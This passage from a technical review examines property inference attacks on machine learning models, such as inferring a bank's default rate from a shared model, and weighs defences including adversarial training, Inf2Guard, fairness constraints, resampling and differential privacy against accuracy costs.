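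They also tried to strengthen the simulated attacker. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 didn't help on this task. Training against five attackers at once lowered the new attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten attackers, the encoder could not learn the task at all. They concluded that developers should not trust the simulated attacker's score and should always train a separate attacker afterwards.

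Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found similar leaks in models for images, text and medical records. From the internal representation of an undefended gender classifier, they correctly inferred a person's race 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Adversarial training lowered their accuracy to 53.3%. They then trained a second network to translate the protected representation into what an unprotected model would have produced, which raised accuracy to 59.4% and recovered about two-thirds of what the defence had removed. Increasing the weight on the defence didn't reliably help, and for the face images it made race easier to infer.

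In both studies, the attackers learned from outputs of the defended encoder itself. Each tweet or photograph they fed into it gave them another training example, whereas a property inference attacker has to apply the defence to a whole shadow model to get one example.

### Attackers who adapt to defended gradients

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent comparison that is closer to property inference. It studies distributed learning, in which several parties train a model together and exchange gradients instead of data. In one experiment, the attacker sees gradients computed from batches of 16 census records. Everyone in a batch is the same sex, and the attacker has to infer which, although the records have no column for sex.

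Li and colleagues compared a static attacker, who learns from undefended gradients, with an adaptive attacker, who applies the defence to the example gradients before learning from them. They measured advantage as how much of the gap the attacker closes between the accuracy of always guessing the more common sex and perfect accuracy. Suri and Evans define advantage differently.

| Defence | Static attacker's advantage | Adaptive attacker's advantage |
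|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Set the smallest 99% of gradient entries to zero | 0 | 0.78 |
| Change the gradient to mislead an attack model | 0 | 1.00 |
| Differentially private noise | about 0 | about 0 |

An advantage of 0.78 works out at a success rate of about 93%, compared with 98% without a defence and 68% for guessing.

The third defence most resembles the bank's. The provider trains a network to infer the sex, then changes the gradient in five small steps that increase the network's error. This completely defeated the static attacker, but the adaptive attacker guessed the sex perfectly. Li and colleagues explain that the steps contain information about the sex. The provider uses the true sex to choose the direction that misleads the network, and since the procedure isn't random, an attacker can learn to recognise that direction.

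A bank that maximises the attacker's error takes the same risk, because it needs the true default rate to compute that error. Trying to leave the attacker undecided is safer in this respect, because the bank can move the attacker's score towards 0.5 without using the true rate. But the adjustment can still encode the rate elsewhere in the model, as the two-parameter example shows.

These success rates don't predict what would happen to the bank. An all-male or all-female batch gives a much stronger signal than a difference of a few percentage points in a default rate, and an attacker can compute thousands of example gradients with little compute. But the experiment shows that a defence can look perfect against a static attacker and still make things worse against one who knows the defence.

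### Attackers with better tools or data

Even a provider that tests against defended shadow models has to choose an attack model, and the real attacker may choose a better one. The differential privacy result above depended on this choice. A gradient has tens of thousands of entries or more, so Li and colleagues compressed it before passing it to the attack model. When they kept only the largest of each group of neighbouring entries, the noise reduced the attacker's advantage to 0.0001. With the same noise, the advantage was 0.82 when they instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most. Reducing that advantage to 0.06 took 15 times as much noise.

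The attacker may also collect different information. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues combined black-box property inference with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer. The amount of alteration needed varies with the property, so they added this amount to the attack model's input. For an image classifier, this raised the attack's accuracy from 89% to 96%. A defence trained on ordinary queries may not protect against this attack.

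Better data also help an attacker. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who try to find out whether a particular person's data, or data for a particular task, was used to train a shared encoder. Attackers who held some of the training records did much better than those who had only new records from the same source. A credit bureau or a former partner of the bank might well hold some of its client records.

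### Properties nobody named

Adversarial training hides only what the simulated attacker is trained to infer. A bank that hides its default rate may still reveal how many of its clients have housing loans. Song and Shmatikov point out that developers must list in advance the attributes they want to hide and have training data in which those attributes vary.

The problem appeared in gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race. Their internal representations still revealed the race of people in new photographs about 61% to 62% of the time, almost the same as after training on all races. The developer couldn't have trained a simulated attacker to infer race from the original photographs, because everyone in them was the same race. This experiment concerns individual photographs, but a bank likewise can't train a simulated attacker to infer a property it hasn't recorded.

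Attackers may also ask a different question about a property the bank did name. Northeastern University's *SNAP* covers "property existence", which is whether the training set contains any records of a certain kind. For example, a rival might want to know whether the bank has any clients in a country under sanctions. A defence trained to make shares of 10% and 20% look alike may not hide the difference between no such records and a few.

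### Planted records

An attacker who can add records to the training data can infer more from the model. In most experiments by Chase and colleagues, property inference hardly worked without planted records. With planted records making up less than 10% of the training data, the attack's accuracy exceeded 90% in every experiment.

For example, suppose a training set has 10,000 clients, and 30% of defaulters buy the product whatever the default rate is. The model predicts that a client will buy if more than half of similar clients did. Without planted records, it predicts "no" for defaulters at either default rate. The attacker then adds 600 invented defaulters who all bought.

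| Default rate | Real defaulters | Real buyers among them | Share of buyers after planting | Prediction for a defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 900/1,600 = 56% | Yes |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 1,200/2,600 = 46% | No |

The attacker can now determine the default rate with a single query. Planting too many records makes the attack fail. With 2,000 planted records, the shares would be 77% and 65%, and the model would predict "yes" in both cases. Chase and colleagues also found that accuracy began to fall when planted records reached about 30% of the data.

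If a bank pools data with others, its simulated attacker should also plant records, because otherwise the defence never trains against the signal those records create.

### Are real attackers this capable?

Defenders can reply that no real attacker has all these advantages. Li and colleagues accept that testing against an attacker with limited data and access shows the realistic risk, while testing against a powerful one shows the worst case. Experiments support the defenders' reply. Suri and Evans found a drop from 97% to 62% when they gave the attacker separate records, and Abascal and colleagues found a gap between strong and weak attackers.

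Limiting access can also help. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who can see only some layers of a network. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8. That figure doesn't apply to property inference, which may exploit different layers. Limiting queries is less practical for the bank, because the black-box attack of Yang and colleagues needs only 1,000 queries and a firm planning a telephone campaign would send many more.

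Other results suggest that weak attackers can still succeed. The gradient attack of Li and colleagues used only 100 example records and correctly ranked 92% of random pairs of batches, one from each sex. The weaker attackers of Abascal and colleagues used no shadow models and also succeeded.

The reply is more convincing about data, which rivals may struggle to obtain, than about knowledge of the defence, which they can read in a paper. A realistic test would therefore give the attacker little data but let it use knowledge of the defence. Yang and colleagues did the opposite. Their attacker received 20,211 records from the same bank as the target, more than a rival could expect, but made no use of the defence.

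To support the reply, a provider would have to test attackers who know the defence, giving them progressively less data from populations progressively less like its own. It would have to show that they do no better than chance even when their data is as plentiful and as similar to its own as real rivals' data is likely to be.

### A protocol for testing the defence

A bank could test its defence as follows.

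1. **Fix the defence.** Settle the code, the leakage weight and the stopping rule, and choose the largest acceptable advantage, perhaps 0.10 by the definition of Suri and Evans. Any later change means starting the test again.
2. **Separate the records.** Divide the clients into a provider's pool and an attacker's pool with nobody in both. Draw training sets with two default rates, such as 10% and 20%, and give them the same size and the same share of buyers. Each pool must contain enough defaulters for the higher rate.
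3. **Build the targets.** Run the whole defence on 800 training sets for each rate from the provider's pool, with new random numbers each time.
4. **Build the attack.** Run the same defence on at least 500 training sets for each rate from the attacker's pool. Train several new attack models on the results, including larger networks, simple thresholds and different sets of queries. Choose the best one using defended shadow models that played no part in training it.
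5. **Attack the targets once.** Report the advantage with a 95% confidence interval, and accept the defence only if the whole interval is below the limit. With 800 independent targets for each rate, an advantage near zero has a margin of about 0.05. Overlapping training sets make the true margin wider.
6. **Check that the attack works.** Train the same kinds of attack model on undefended shadow models and use them on undefended targets. If they fail there too, a low score in step 5 says little about the defence. Include undefended models that stopped training early at the same accuracy, to see whether the defence does better than this simple alternative.
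7. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the test with the wrong leakage weight, fewer auxiliary records, records from another bank, default rates that are closer together and other sensitive properties. If the bank pools data, add planted records.

The 2,600 defended models in steps 3 and 4 would take about four days on one machine at the speed of D-S²HARE's white-box version. The runs are independent, so ten machines could finish them in less than half a day.

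## How much predictive accuracy does the protection cost?

Yang and colleagues point out that a shared model has commercial value only if it still predicts well. The accuracy losses measured so far look small. Property unlearning lost less than one percentage point on average, the decoy-value defence lost up to 1.3 points, and accuracy stayed near 90% with D-S²HARE. These experiments don't show whether a better defence would avoid the loss entirely. For some secrets, any defence must reduce accuracy, because the secret overlaps with what the model has to predict.

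### When hiding a trait must cause errors

In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) proved a lower bound on the loss of predictive accuracy for attribute inference, where the secret is a trait of each person. A data owner passes every record $X$ through an encoder $f$ and shares only the result, $f(X)$. A customer uses $f(X)$ to predict a label $Y$, such as whether the person earns over $50,000. An attacker uses it to guess a trait $A$, such as the person's sex. The owner trains the encoder against a simulated attacker with the same kind of min-max objective as the bank's.

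Let $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ be the customer's error rates for the two groups, and let Adv be the largest advantage any attacker can reach. The bound is

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_0, Y_1) - \sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\Big)^2,$$

and it applies when $\mathrm{Adv} \le d_{JS}^2$. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ measures how differently the labels are distributed in the two groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same share of high earners, and 1 if everyone in one group is a high earner and nobody in the other is. To compute it, take the average of the two distributions, find the KL divergence of each distribution from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences.

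The proof bounds the distance between men's and women's true incomes by the sum of three distances: from men's incomes to the predictions for men, from those to the predictions for women, and from there to women's incomes. Prediction errors limit the first and last distances. The attacker's advantage limits the second, because anyone can use the predictions to guess a person's sex. If men's and women's incomes differ and the second distance is small, the prediction errors must be large enough to account for the rest of the difference.

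Zhao and colleagues used Adult, a benchmark built from US census records, in which 31.2% of the 30,527 men and 11.4% of the 14,695 women are high earners. The squared distance $d_{JS}^2$ is 0.044, so if the encoder hides sex perfectly, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 2.2 percentage points.

That is a weak bound. Running the same three steps with plain differences in rates, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true shares of high earners, gives

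$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1| - \mathrm{Adv}.$$

| Attacker's advantage | Minimum sum of errors, Jensen–Shannon version | Minimum sum of errors, plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 19.9 points |
| 0.01 | 0.6 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.05 | does not apply | 14.9 points |
| 0.20 | does not apply | 0 |

Suppose a customer could predict everyone's income perfectly before the owner hid sex. Afterwards, the customer must label the same share of men and women as high earners. The most accurate way to do this is to keep the men's predictions right and raise the share for women to 31.2%, which mislabels 19.9% of women. Women are about a third of the data, so overall accuracy falls from 100% to 93.5%.

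No real model predicts income perfectly, though. At 85% accuracy, a typical figure for Adult, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 22 percentage points, however the errors are divided between the two groups. Such a model satisfies even the stronger bound without any protection, so the bound doesn't show whether protection would lower its accuracy.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the protection barely reduced predictive accuracy. With an unprotected encoder, income accuracy was 85.0%, and the attacker inferred sex with 74.1% accuracy. With a leakage weight of 5, income accuracy was 84.6%, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 67.4%, about the same as always guessing "man".

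### A trait and how common it is

The bank instead wants to hide how many of its clients defaulted, and a model can use default status without revealing that number.

Suppose 30% of defaulters and 10% of other clients buy the product, whatever the default rate. An accurate telemarketing model gives defaulters a score of 30% and everyone else 10%. These two scores would be the same for a bank with a 10% default rate and a bank with a 20% default rate. The model depends heavily on whether a client has defaulted, but nobody can infer the default rate from its answers, so the bank doesn't need to give up any accuracy to protect it.

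Removing the default column would make things worse. If no other column helps, the model can only give every client the average, which is 12% at the first bank and 14% at the second, so a single query reveals the default rate.

Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022) showed in *Distribution inference risks* that the tradeoff between accuracy and protection depends on the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. A model that learned this expectation exactly would leak nothing about the property if the expectation is the same for both values of the property. If it differs, a better model leaks more, which they call a "no-free-lunch situation". In their example, a shop's model predicts surfboard sales from the month. Sales peak in June to August if the customers live in the northern hemisphere and in December to February if they live in the southern, so an accurate model reveals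 where they live.

For the bank, this would happen if defaults rise in recessions and clients who haven't defaulted also spend less because of the recession. Suppose those clients buy 10% of the time when the default rate is 10%, but only 7% of the time when it is 20%. To hide the rate, the bank has to give them the same score in both cases, perhaps 8.5%. The probability is then wrong, but a customer who only wants a yes or no isn't affected, because the answer is "no" for any score below 50%.

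Hartmann and colleagues also describe two kinds of leak that come from defects in the model. The first occurs when the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true relation is $Y = X + 1$ and the provider fits a line through the origin, $Y = \beta X$. The slope will be near 2 if the training values of $X$ lie near 1, and near 1.5 if they lie near 2, so it reveals which values the training data had. The second occurs when there is too little data, because the random errors in the fitted parameters are larger when the features vary less, and so leak information about that variation. The provider can reduce both leaks by building a better model, which also improves accuracy. But Hartmann and colleagues warn against collecting more data before checking for the no-free-lunch case, in which a better fit increases the leak.

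The proofs are for linear regression, and the experiments with neural networks use synthetic data. The rule also concerns only the function a model computes, so a white-box attacker may still find a difference in the parameters even when a black-box attacker would find none.

### How Inf2Guard trains its three networks

Inf2Guard, the method of Noorbakhsh and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to put the trade-off into the training objective. It starts from two aims. A data set $X$ with labels $y$ and property $P$ goes through an encoder, which produces a representation $R = f(X)$. The mutual information $I(R;P)$ should be small and $I(R;y)$ should be large. Two further networks estimate these quantities: a property guesser $q_\Psi$, which predicts $P$ from $R$, and a label predictor $q_\Omega$, which predicts each record's label. The full objective is

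$$\max_f \Big[\lambda \min_\Psi \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\Psi(P \mid f(X))\big] + (1-\lambda)\max_\Omega \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\Omega(y \mid f(X))\big]\Big].$$

The encoder competes with the property guesser and cooperates with the label predictor. Training goes as follows.

1. Draw thousands of small data sets from a large reference set, each with a known value of $P$, such as the share of women.
2. Pass every record through the encoder, and combine the results for each data set into one list of numbers by averaging them or taking the maximum of each entry.
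3. Compute the guesser's loss $L_1$ on these lists and the label predictor's loss $L_2$ on the individual records.
4. Move the guesser's parameters to lower $L_1$ and the label predictor's to lower $L_2$.
5. Move the encoder's parameters to raise $\lambda L_1 - (1-\lambda) L_2$, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues derive the privacy term from an upper bound on the leakage, $I(R;P)$. Minimizing the full bound would limit the leakage, but their final objective keeps only one of its two terms. That term plus the constant $H(P)$ is only a lower bound on the leakage, and this bound is looser when the guesser is weak.

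### What its two theorems assume

The leakage guarantee is the upper bound on attack success given earlier, which depends on $H(P \mid R)$, the attacker's remaining uncertainty about $P$ after seeing $R$. Zhao and colleagues had already proved the same formula for traits of individuals. The guarantee requires a binary property and an attacker who learns about $P$ only from $R$, so it doesn't cover a rival who has also read the bank's annual report.

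Zhao and colleagues applied the formula using the loss of the best attacker they had trained in place of the true uncertainty. That loss can be higher than the true uncertainty but not lower. If the true uncertainty is 0.5 bits and a mediocre attacker's loss is 0.9 bits, the provider will calculate that no attacker can succeed more than 84% of the time, but the formula's ceiling for the true value is 93%.

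The trade-off theorem has nearly the same form as the plain bound above:

$$\mathrm{Risk} \;\ge\; \Delta - 2B\,C_L\,\mathrm{Adv}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in the share of positive labels between data sets with one value of the property and those with the other. The theorem assumes a binary label, a binary property, representations no longer than $B$, and a label predictor whose output changes by at most $C_L$ for each unit of change in the representation (a Lipschitz condition). The proof bounds the sum of the error rates on the two kinds of data set, although Noorbakhsh and colleagues call it the overall risk. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall error is half that sum.

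For example, some census data sets might have 20% women and others 50%. If men and women earn as they do in the Adult data set, 27.3% of people in the first group are high earners and 21.3% in the second, so $\Delta$ is 6 points. Hiding the share of women perfectly forces an average error of at least 3 points. With $B = 1$ and $C_L = 5$, the theorem gives no bound once the attacker's advantage exceeds 0.006. The plain version, $\Delta - \mathrm{Adv}$, gives a bound until the advantage reaches 0.06. This bound is never weaker than the theorem's, because a predictor that gives both answers must have $2BC_L \ge 1$.

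### Inf2Guard's results

Noorbakhsh and colleagues hid the share of women in three kinds of data: census records, X-rays of hands and photographs of celebrities. The models predicted, respectively, whether a person had a high income, was older than 11, or was smiling. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its output, using the same architecture and training data as the guesser. The table shows the results with averaged representations. The second column gives $\lambda$ converted to the bank's leakage weight.

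| $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ | Census: accuracy | Census: attack | X-rays: accuracy | X-rays: attack | Smiles: accuracy | Smiles: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 68% | 83% | 52% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 80% | 61% | 82% | 25% | 91% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 78% | 52% | 82% | 24% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 76% | 34% | 80% | 19% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | no task loss | 45% | 26% | 50% | 15% | 53% | 10% |
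| Guessing | | | 25% | | 14% | | 9% |

On the images, the encoder hid most of the information and lost two or three points of accuracy. On the census records, it lost nine points, and the attacker still did better than chance. Those nine points may be nearly all of the model's advantage over always answering "low income". In the Adult dataset, that answer is right 75.2% of the time, so if these census records have a similar mix, a model with 76% accuracy is barely more accurate than giving the same answer every time.

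The attacker in this experiment infers the share of women in a batch of records that somebody has just passed through the encoder. For the photographs, a batch holds between 2 and 20 pictures, so the attacker is in effect counting women. The bank's attacker instead has the finished model and wants to learn about the records used to train it. It receives no representations of the bank's clients. Noorbakhsh and colleagues didn't test whether their encoder reveals the make-up of its own training set, which would require training many encoders on different data sets and attacking each one. They also assumed that the attacker can't access the encoder's parameters.

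An attacker who targets a batch also has an advantage that a defence for individuals may overlook. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes how weak evidence about each record can average out into strong evidence about the batch. Suppose an attacker correctly classifies only 55% of defaulters and 55% of other clients. It will label about 46% of records "defaulter" if the default rate is 10%, and 47% if the rate is 20%. By using 46.5% as the cut-off, the attacker can choose the right rate 84% of the time with 10,000 records and 99.9% of the time with 100,000.

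### How to read a trade-off curve

A single pair of numbers, such as 76% accuracy and 34% attack success, is not enough to judge a defence. A provider should train models at many leakage weights, attack each of them with new attackers who know the defence, and plot accuracy against attack success. Equal weights need not give equal protection, so the provider should compare the accuracy of two methods at the same attack success. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compared Inf2Guard this way with adding random noise to the representations. At 34% attack success on the census data, Inf2Guard had 76% accuracy and the noise method had 52%.

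The paper concludes that combining records by taking the maximum is slightly worse than averaging them. On the census data, however, the maximum looks better by five percentage points of accuracy when attack success is about the same. Averaging with $\lambda = 0.5$ gave 78% accuracy at an attack success of 52%, while taking the maximum with $\lambda = 0.25$ gave 83% at 51%.

A crude benchmark is to toss a weighted coin and release either the undefended model or a useless one that always gives the same answer. This would be a poor defence in practice, since an unlucky toss releases the undefended model, but a good defence should beat its average accuracy when the coin is weighted to give the same average attack success. On the X-rays, at an attack success of 19%, the coin toss averages 54% accuracy, far below Inf2Guard's 80%. On the census data, at an attack success of 34%, Inf2Guard's 76%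 is no improvement on the coin toss, which averages 77% if the constant answer is again assumed to be 75.2% accurate.

Differences of this size may be noise, because Noorbakhsh and colleagues report single figures without error bars. Their figures do seem to vary between tests. In a further test, the attacker wrongly assumed that the averaging encoder took the maximum. This assumption can't affect the encoder's accuracy, yet census accuracy at $\lambda = 0.75$ is 81% in that test (four points lower than without the protection) and 76% in the main one (nine points lower).

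Zhao and colleagues repeated each run ten times and report standard deviations. At a leakage weight of 0.1, accuracy at predicting income fell by 0.05 points, about one standard error, so the true loss could be zero. At a weight of 5, it fell by 0.45 points, about eight standard errors, which is too much to be chance.

Zhao and colleagues report the attacker's plain accuracy, which can miss a leak when one group is larger. In Adult, men make up 85% of high earners and 62% of low earners. Even an attacker who knew everyone's true income class would maximise accuracy by answering "man" every time, and would score 67.5%, the same as an attacker who knew nothing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for men and for women, reveals the leak. Answering "man" for high earners and "woman" for low earners gives a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

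Plain accuracy can also make a defence look successful when the attacker has simply failed to learn. With the maximum-entropy method of Roy and Boddeti at a weight of 5, the attacker's accuracy averaged 57%, ten points lower than with the other methods, with a standard deviation of 17 points. An attacker that answered "man" for everyone in seven runs and "woman" for everyone in three would produce almost exactly these figures. If so, the attacker learned nothing in any run, and the protection looks stronger only because the attacker answered "woman" in three of them. Income accuracy in these runs averaged 78.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the method's predictive accuracy was also unstable.

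### What average accuracy hides

Unequal classes cause the same problem on the customer's side. Suppose 117 of 1,000 clients would buy. One model picks out 63 clients, of whom 40 buy. Another picks out 143, of whom 80 buy. Both make 100 mistakes and are 90% accurate, but the second finds twice as many buyers. A defence could turn the second model into the first without changing its accuracy.

A defence can damage a model's scores without changing any of its yes-or-no answers. A model is calibrated if, among clients with a score of 10%, about 10% buy. In the recession example, the bank gave clients a score of 8.5% when the true rate was either 10% or 7%. A firm planning 1,000 calls to these clients would expect 85 sales but get 100 or 70, depending on the true rate. The error would throw off the firm's budget without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

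The loss of accuracy can also be concentrated in one group. In the Adult example with perfect predictions, overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points, and all the errors were among women, 19.9% of whom were mislabelled. Losses in small groups are the easiest to overlook because they change the average least. If 10% of the bank's clients are defaulters and the defence lowers accuracy among them by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only one point. A defence that hides the default rate is also most likely to affect predictions for defaulters, so the bank should at least report accuracy separately for clients with and without a default.

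### Does fairness training give privacy as well?

Companies may already be paying part of this cost for another reason. Demographic parity, one definition of group fairness, requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate in each group. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, showed that this also limits attribute inference. If an attacker sees only a model's yes-or-no answers, the best possible balanced accuracy is

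$$\tfrac12\,(1 + \text{gap}),$$

where the gap is the difference between the groups' positive rates. With rates of 25% for men and 9% for women, an attacker can reach 58%. With equal rates, nobody can do better than 50%.

The experiments covered two training methods. Adversarial debiasing uses the same game as the bank example, but the secret is a trait of individuals. The other method combines several classifiers so that the mixture meets the fairness constraint. On census data, an attacker who saw an ordinary model's scores could infer sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% and race with 61%. After adversarial debiasing, both figures were close to 50%.

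Aalmoes and colleagues report a much larger accuracy loss than Zhao and colleagues. With the mixture method, accuracy dropped by 15% on census data and by 5% on a task that predicts how much medical care patients use. If the census model started near 85%, it ended below the 75% it would get by always answering "low income". Always giving that answer is perfectly fair by this definition and leaks nothing, so a loss that large comes from the training method rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

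The choice of fairness definition also matters. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in each group, rather than the same rate of positive answers. A perfect income predictor meets this requirement because it makes no errors in either group, but its answers still reveal income and therefore something about sex. Aalmoes and colleagues found that training for equalised odds did not stop their attack.

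It is less clear that fairness hides a statistic of the training set. In 2021, Suri and Evans suggested that fairness and this kind of leakage might be linked. Aalmoes and colleagues write that group fairness can increase the risk, citing *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Naidu (2026) argues that fairness training reduces it, in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*. Naidu trains a model on one group, such as men, then trains it further on the other group plus a fifth of the original data, with a penalty for violating equalised odds. On census data from California, the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 points. On criminal records, where race was the secret, the difference between racial groups rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

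Naidu counts a difference below ten points as undetectable, but the loss test of Suri and Evans depends only on which group the model predicts better. If models that started with men are always 2.5 points more accurate on men, the attacker is right every time. Naidu also proves that the attacker's advantage is at most the violation of equalised odds times a weight between 0 and 1. But the proof compares one model's rates of positive answers in two populations, whereas the attacker has to tell apart models trained on different populations.

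The telemarketing model without a default column is a counterexample to any broader reading. It gives every client the same score, whether or not they defaulted, so it satisfies both definitions of fairness. But that score is 12% when the default rate is 10% and 14% when the rate is 20%, so anyone who sees it can tell which of the two rates applies.

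## How do other defences compare?

A provider can also hide a property without simulating an attacker. The most direct way is to change the training data so that it no longer has the real default rate.

### Resampling and noise

Suppose the bank has 10,000 clients and decides that every training set will hold 8,000 records, 5% of them defaulters. If its default rate is 10%, it randomly picks 400 of its 1,000 defaulters and 7,600 of its 9,000 other clients. If the rate is 20%, it picks 400 of 2,000 and 7,600 of 8,000. Either way, an attacker who infers the training set's default rate exactly gets 5%. Even the best attack model can't reveal the bank's actual rate unless defaulters or other clients behave differently at the two rates, as in the recession example.

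Resampling also stops the telemarketing model without a default column from leaking the default rate. Before resampling, the model gave every client a score of 12% or 14%, depending on that rate. After resampling, the score is 11% in both cases. The drawbacks are that the bank has to discard 2,000 records and the score is slightly too low.

In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues proposed adding records instead. That keeps all the data, but Suri and colleagues point out that most providers already train on everything they have. Suri's team therefore tested two versions that need no new records: under-sampling, which drops records of the more common kind, and over-sampling, which duplicates records of the rarer kind.

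They also tested two kinds of noise. Differentially private training caps each record's influence on each training step and adds random noise to the step. Label flipping, which Ganju and colleagues suggested, relabels a random share of buyers as non-buyers and vice versa.

The attacker in these tests sees only the target's answers and compares them with the answers of 50 shadow models for each candidate proportion. The table gives the results for census data, where the attacker has to distinguish a training set with equal numbers of men and women from one with a different mix. Attack success is the average over the other mixes.

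| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack success, ordinary attacker | Attack success, attacker copies the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | |
| Under-sampling | 77.5% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Over-sampling | 77.3% | 51.9% | not reported |
| Private training, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| Private training, $\varepsilon = 0.12$ | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 77.3% | 78.9% | not reported |
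| 40% of labels flipped | 74.9% | 70.0% | not reported |

Against an ordinary attacker, resampling is clearly the best of these, and it lowers model performance by about half a percentage point. Suri and colleagues call it the only reliably effective defence in their experiments, but their appendix weakens that conclusion. When the attacker under-sampled the data for its shadow models in the same way, attack success on the census data rose from 56.7% to 80.4%, almost as high as with no defence. On celebrity photographs it rose from 53.7% to 64.7%, though on hand X-rays it fell from 59.1% to 50%.

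The size of the training set is probably one clue for the attacker. Suppose the bank dropped only as many defaulters as needed to reach 5%. It would keep 9,474 records if its default rate was 10%, but 8,421 if the rate was 20%. A model trained on fewer records behaves a little differently, and an attacker can learn that difference from resampled shadow models. Fixing the size in advance, as in the first example, removes this clue.

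An attacker who already knows some of the bank's defaulters could instead run membership inference on them and count how many were in the training set. The count would help distinguish the two cases, because the bank would have kept 47% of its defaulters in the first and 21% in the second. Suri and colleagues found this attack weak, with success rates of 57.1% on the census data and 65.9% on the X-rays, where the attacker knew a large part of the training set. Resampling can also harm particular groups. On the X-rays, precision changed by as much as 20% in opposite directions for different groups.

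Yang and colleagues report in plots that D-S²HARE beats resampling, but they resampled by removing a fixed fraction of the defaulters, between 20% and 80%, instead of aiming for a fixed default rate. Removing 80% turns a default rate of 10% into 2.2% and one of 20% into 4.8%, so anyone who knows the fraction can calculate the original rate. Nobody has yet compared adversarial training with resampling to a fixed default rate and dataset size.

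Differentially private training, which adds noise, worked less well than adversarial training. It seemed to help until the attacker trained its shadow models with the same noise, and then the attack succeeded more often than it did against undefended models. Suri and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent protection came from a mismatch between noisy target models and noise-free shadow models. An attacker can easily remove that mismatch, because organisations that use differential privacy often publish their $\varepsilon$.

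Label flipping has a similar weakness. If the bank flips a share $r$ of labels, a true score $s$ becomes

$$r + (1-2r)\,s.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the scores of 12% and 14% become 27.2% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2 but remains, and the scores are useless for planning a campaign until someone converts them back. On the celebrity photographs, flipping 40% of labels left a classifier only slightly better than guessing.

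Across all their defences, Suri and colleagues found that models with better task accuracy tended to leak more. That suggests noise protects a property mainly by stopping the model from learning. Stopping training early doesn't help, because in most cases leakage was already high after one pass through the data, before the model was good at its task. Training for too long reduced leakage, but overfitted models are more exposed to membership inference. Adversarial training in its better-known sense, with altered inputs, increased leakage at moderate strength. On the celebrity photographs it raised attack success from 85.3% to 88.3%, and success fell to 58.9% only when task accuracy had dropped from 91.6% to 75.7%.

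### Rescaling neurons

Ganju and colleagues also suggested disguising the parameters of a finished model. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

so the provider can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing any answer. In the earlier two-neuron example, the list (1, 3, 2, 5) could become (4, 0.75, 2, 5).

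This defence doesn't reduce accuracy, but Stock and colleagues note that it works only for ReLU and LeakyReLU. With a sigmoid activation, for example, doubling the input doesn't double the output. The defence also does nothing against black-box attackers, because the model's outputs stay the same. White-box attackers can undo it by scaling every neuron to a standard size before they train the attack model. Suri and colleagues thought it so unlikely to help that they didn't test it.

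### Preparing the data differently

Stock and colleagues tested several simple ways of processing the training data as defences against white-box attacks, with 40 target models for each data set. The secrets were whether the digit images (MNIST) had been darkened, whether the face photographs (UTKFace) included Black people, and the sex ratio in the census data.

| Data set | Processing | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in task accuracy |
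|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 100% | 51% | −1.3 points |
| MNIST | Random black and white dots | 100% | 62% | −1 point |
| UTKFace | Gaussian noise | 86.5% | 52% | −13 points |
| UTKFace | Random black and white dots | 86.5% | 53% | −4.4 points |
| UTKFace | Mirroring | 86.5% | 76.5% | +3.1 points |
| Census | Coarser personal details ($k$-anonymity) | 91.5% | 63% | −1.4 to −3.5 points |
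| Census | Sex column replaced by a constant | 91.5% | 63.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 points |
| Census | Synthetic records | 91.5% | 61.5% | −1.4 to −3.5 points |

Stock and colleagues consider synthetic data the most promising of these defences for tabular data. But with 40 target models, differences of a point or two between the three census methods could easily be due to chance.

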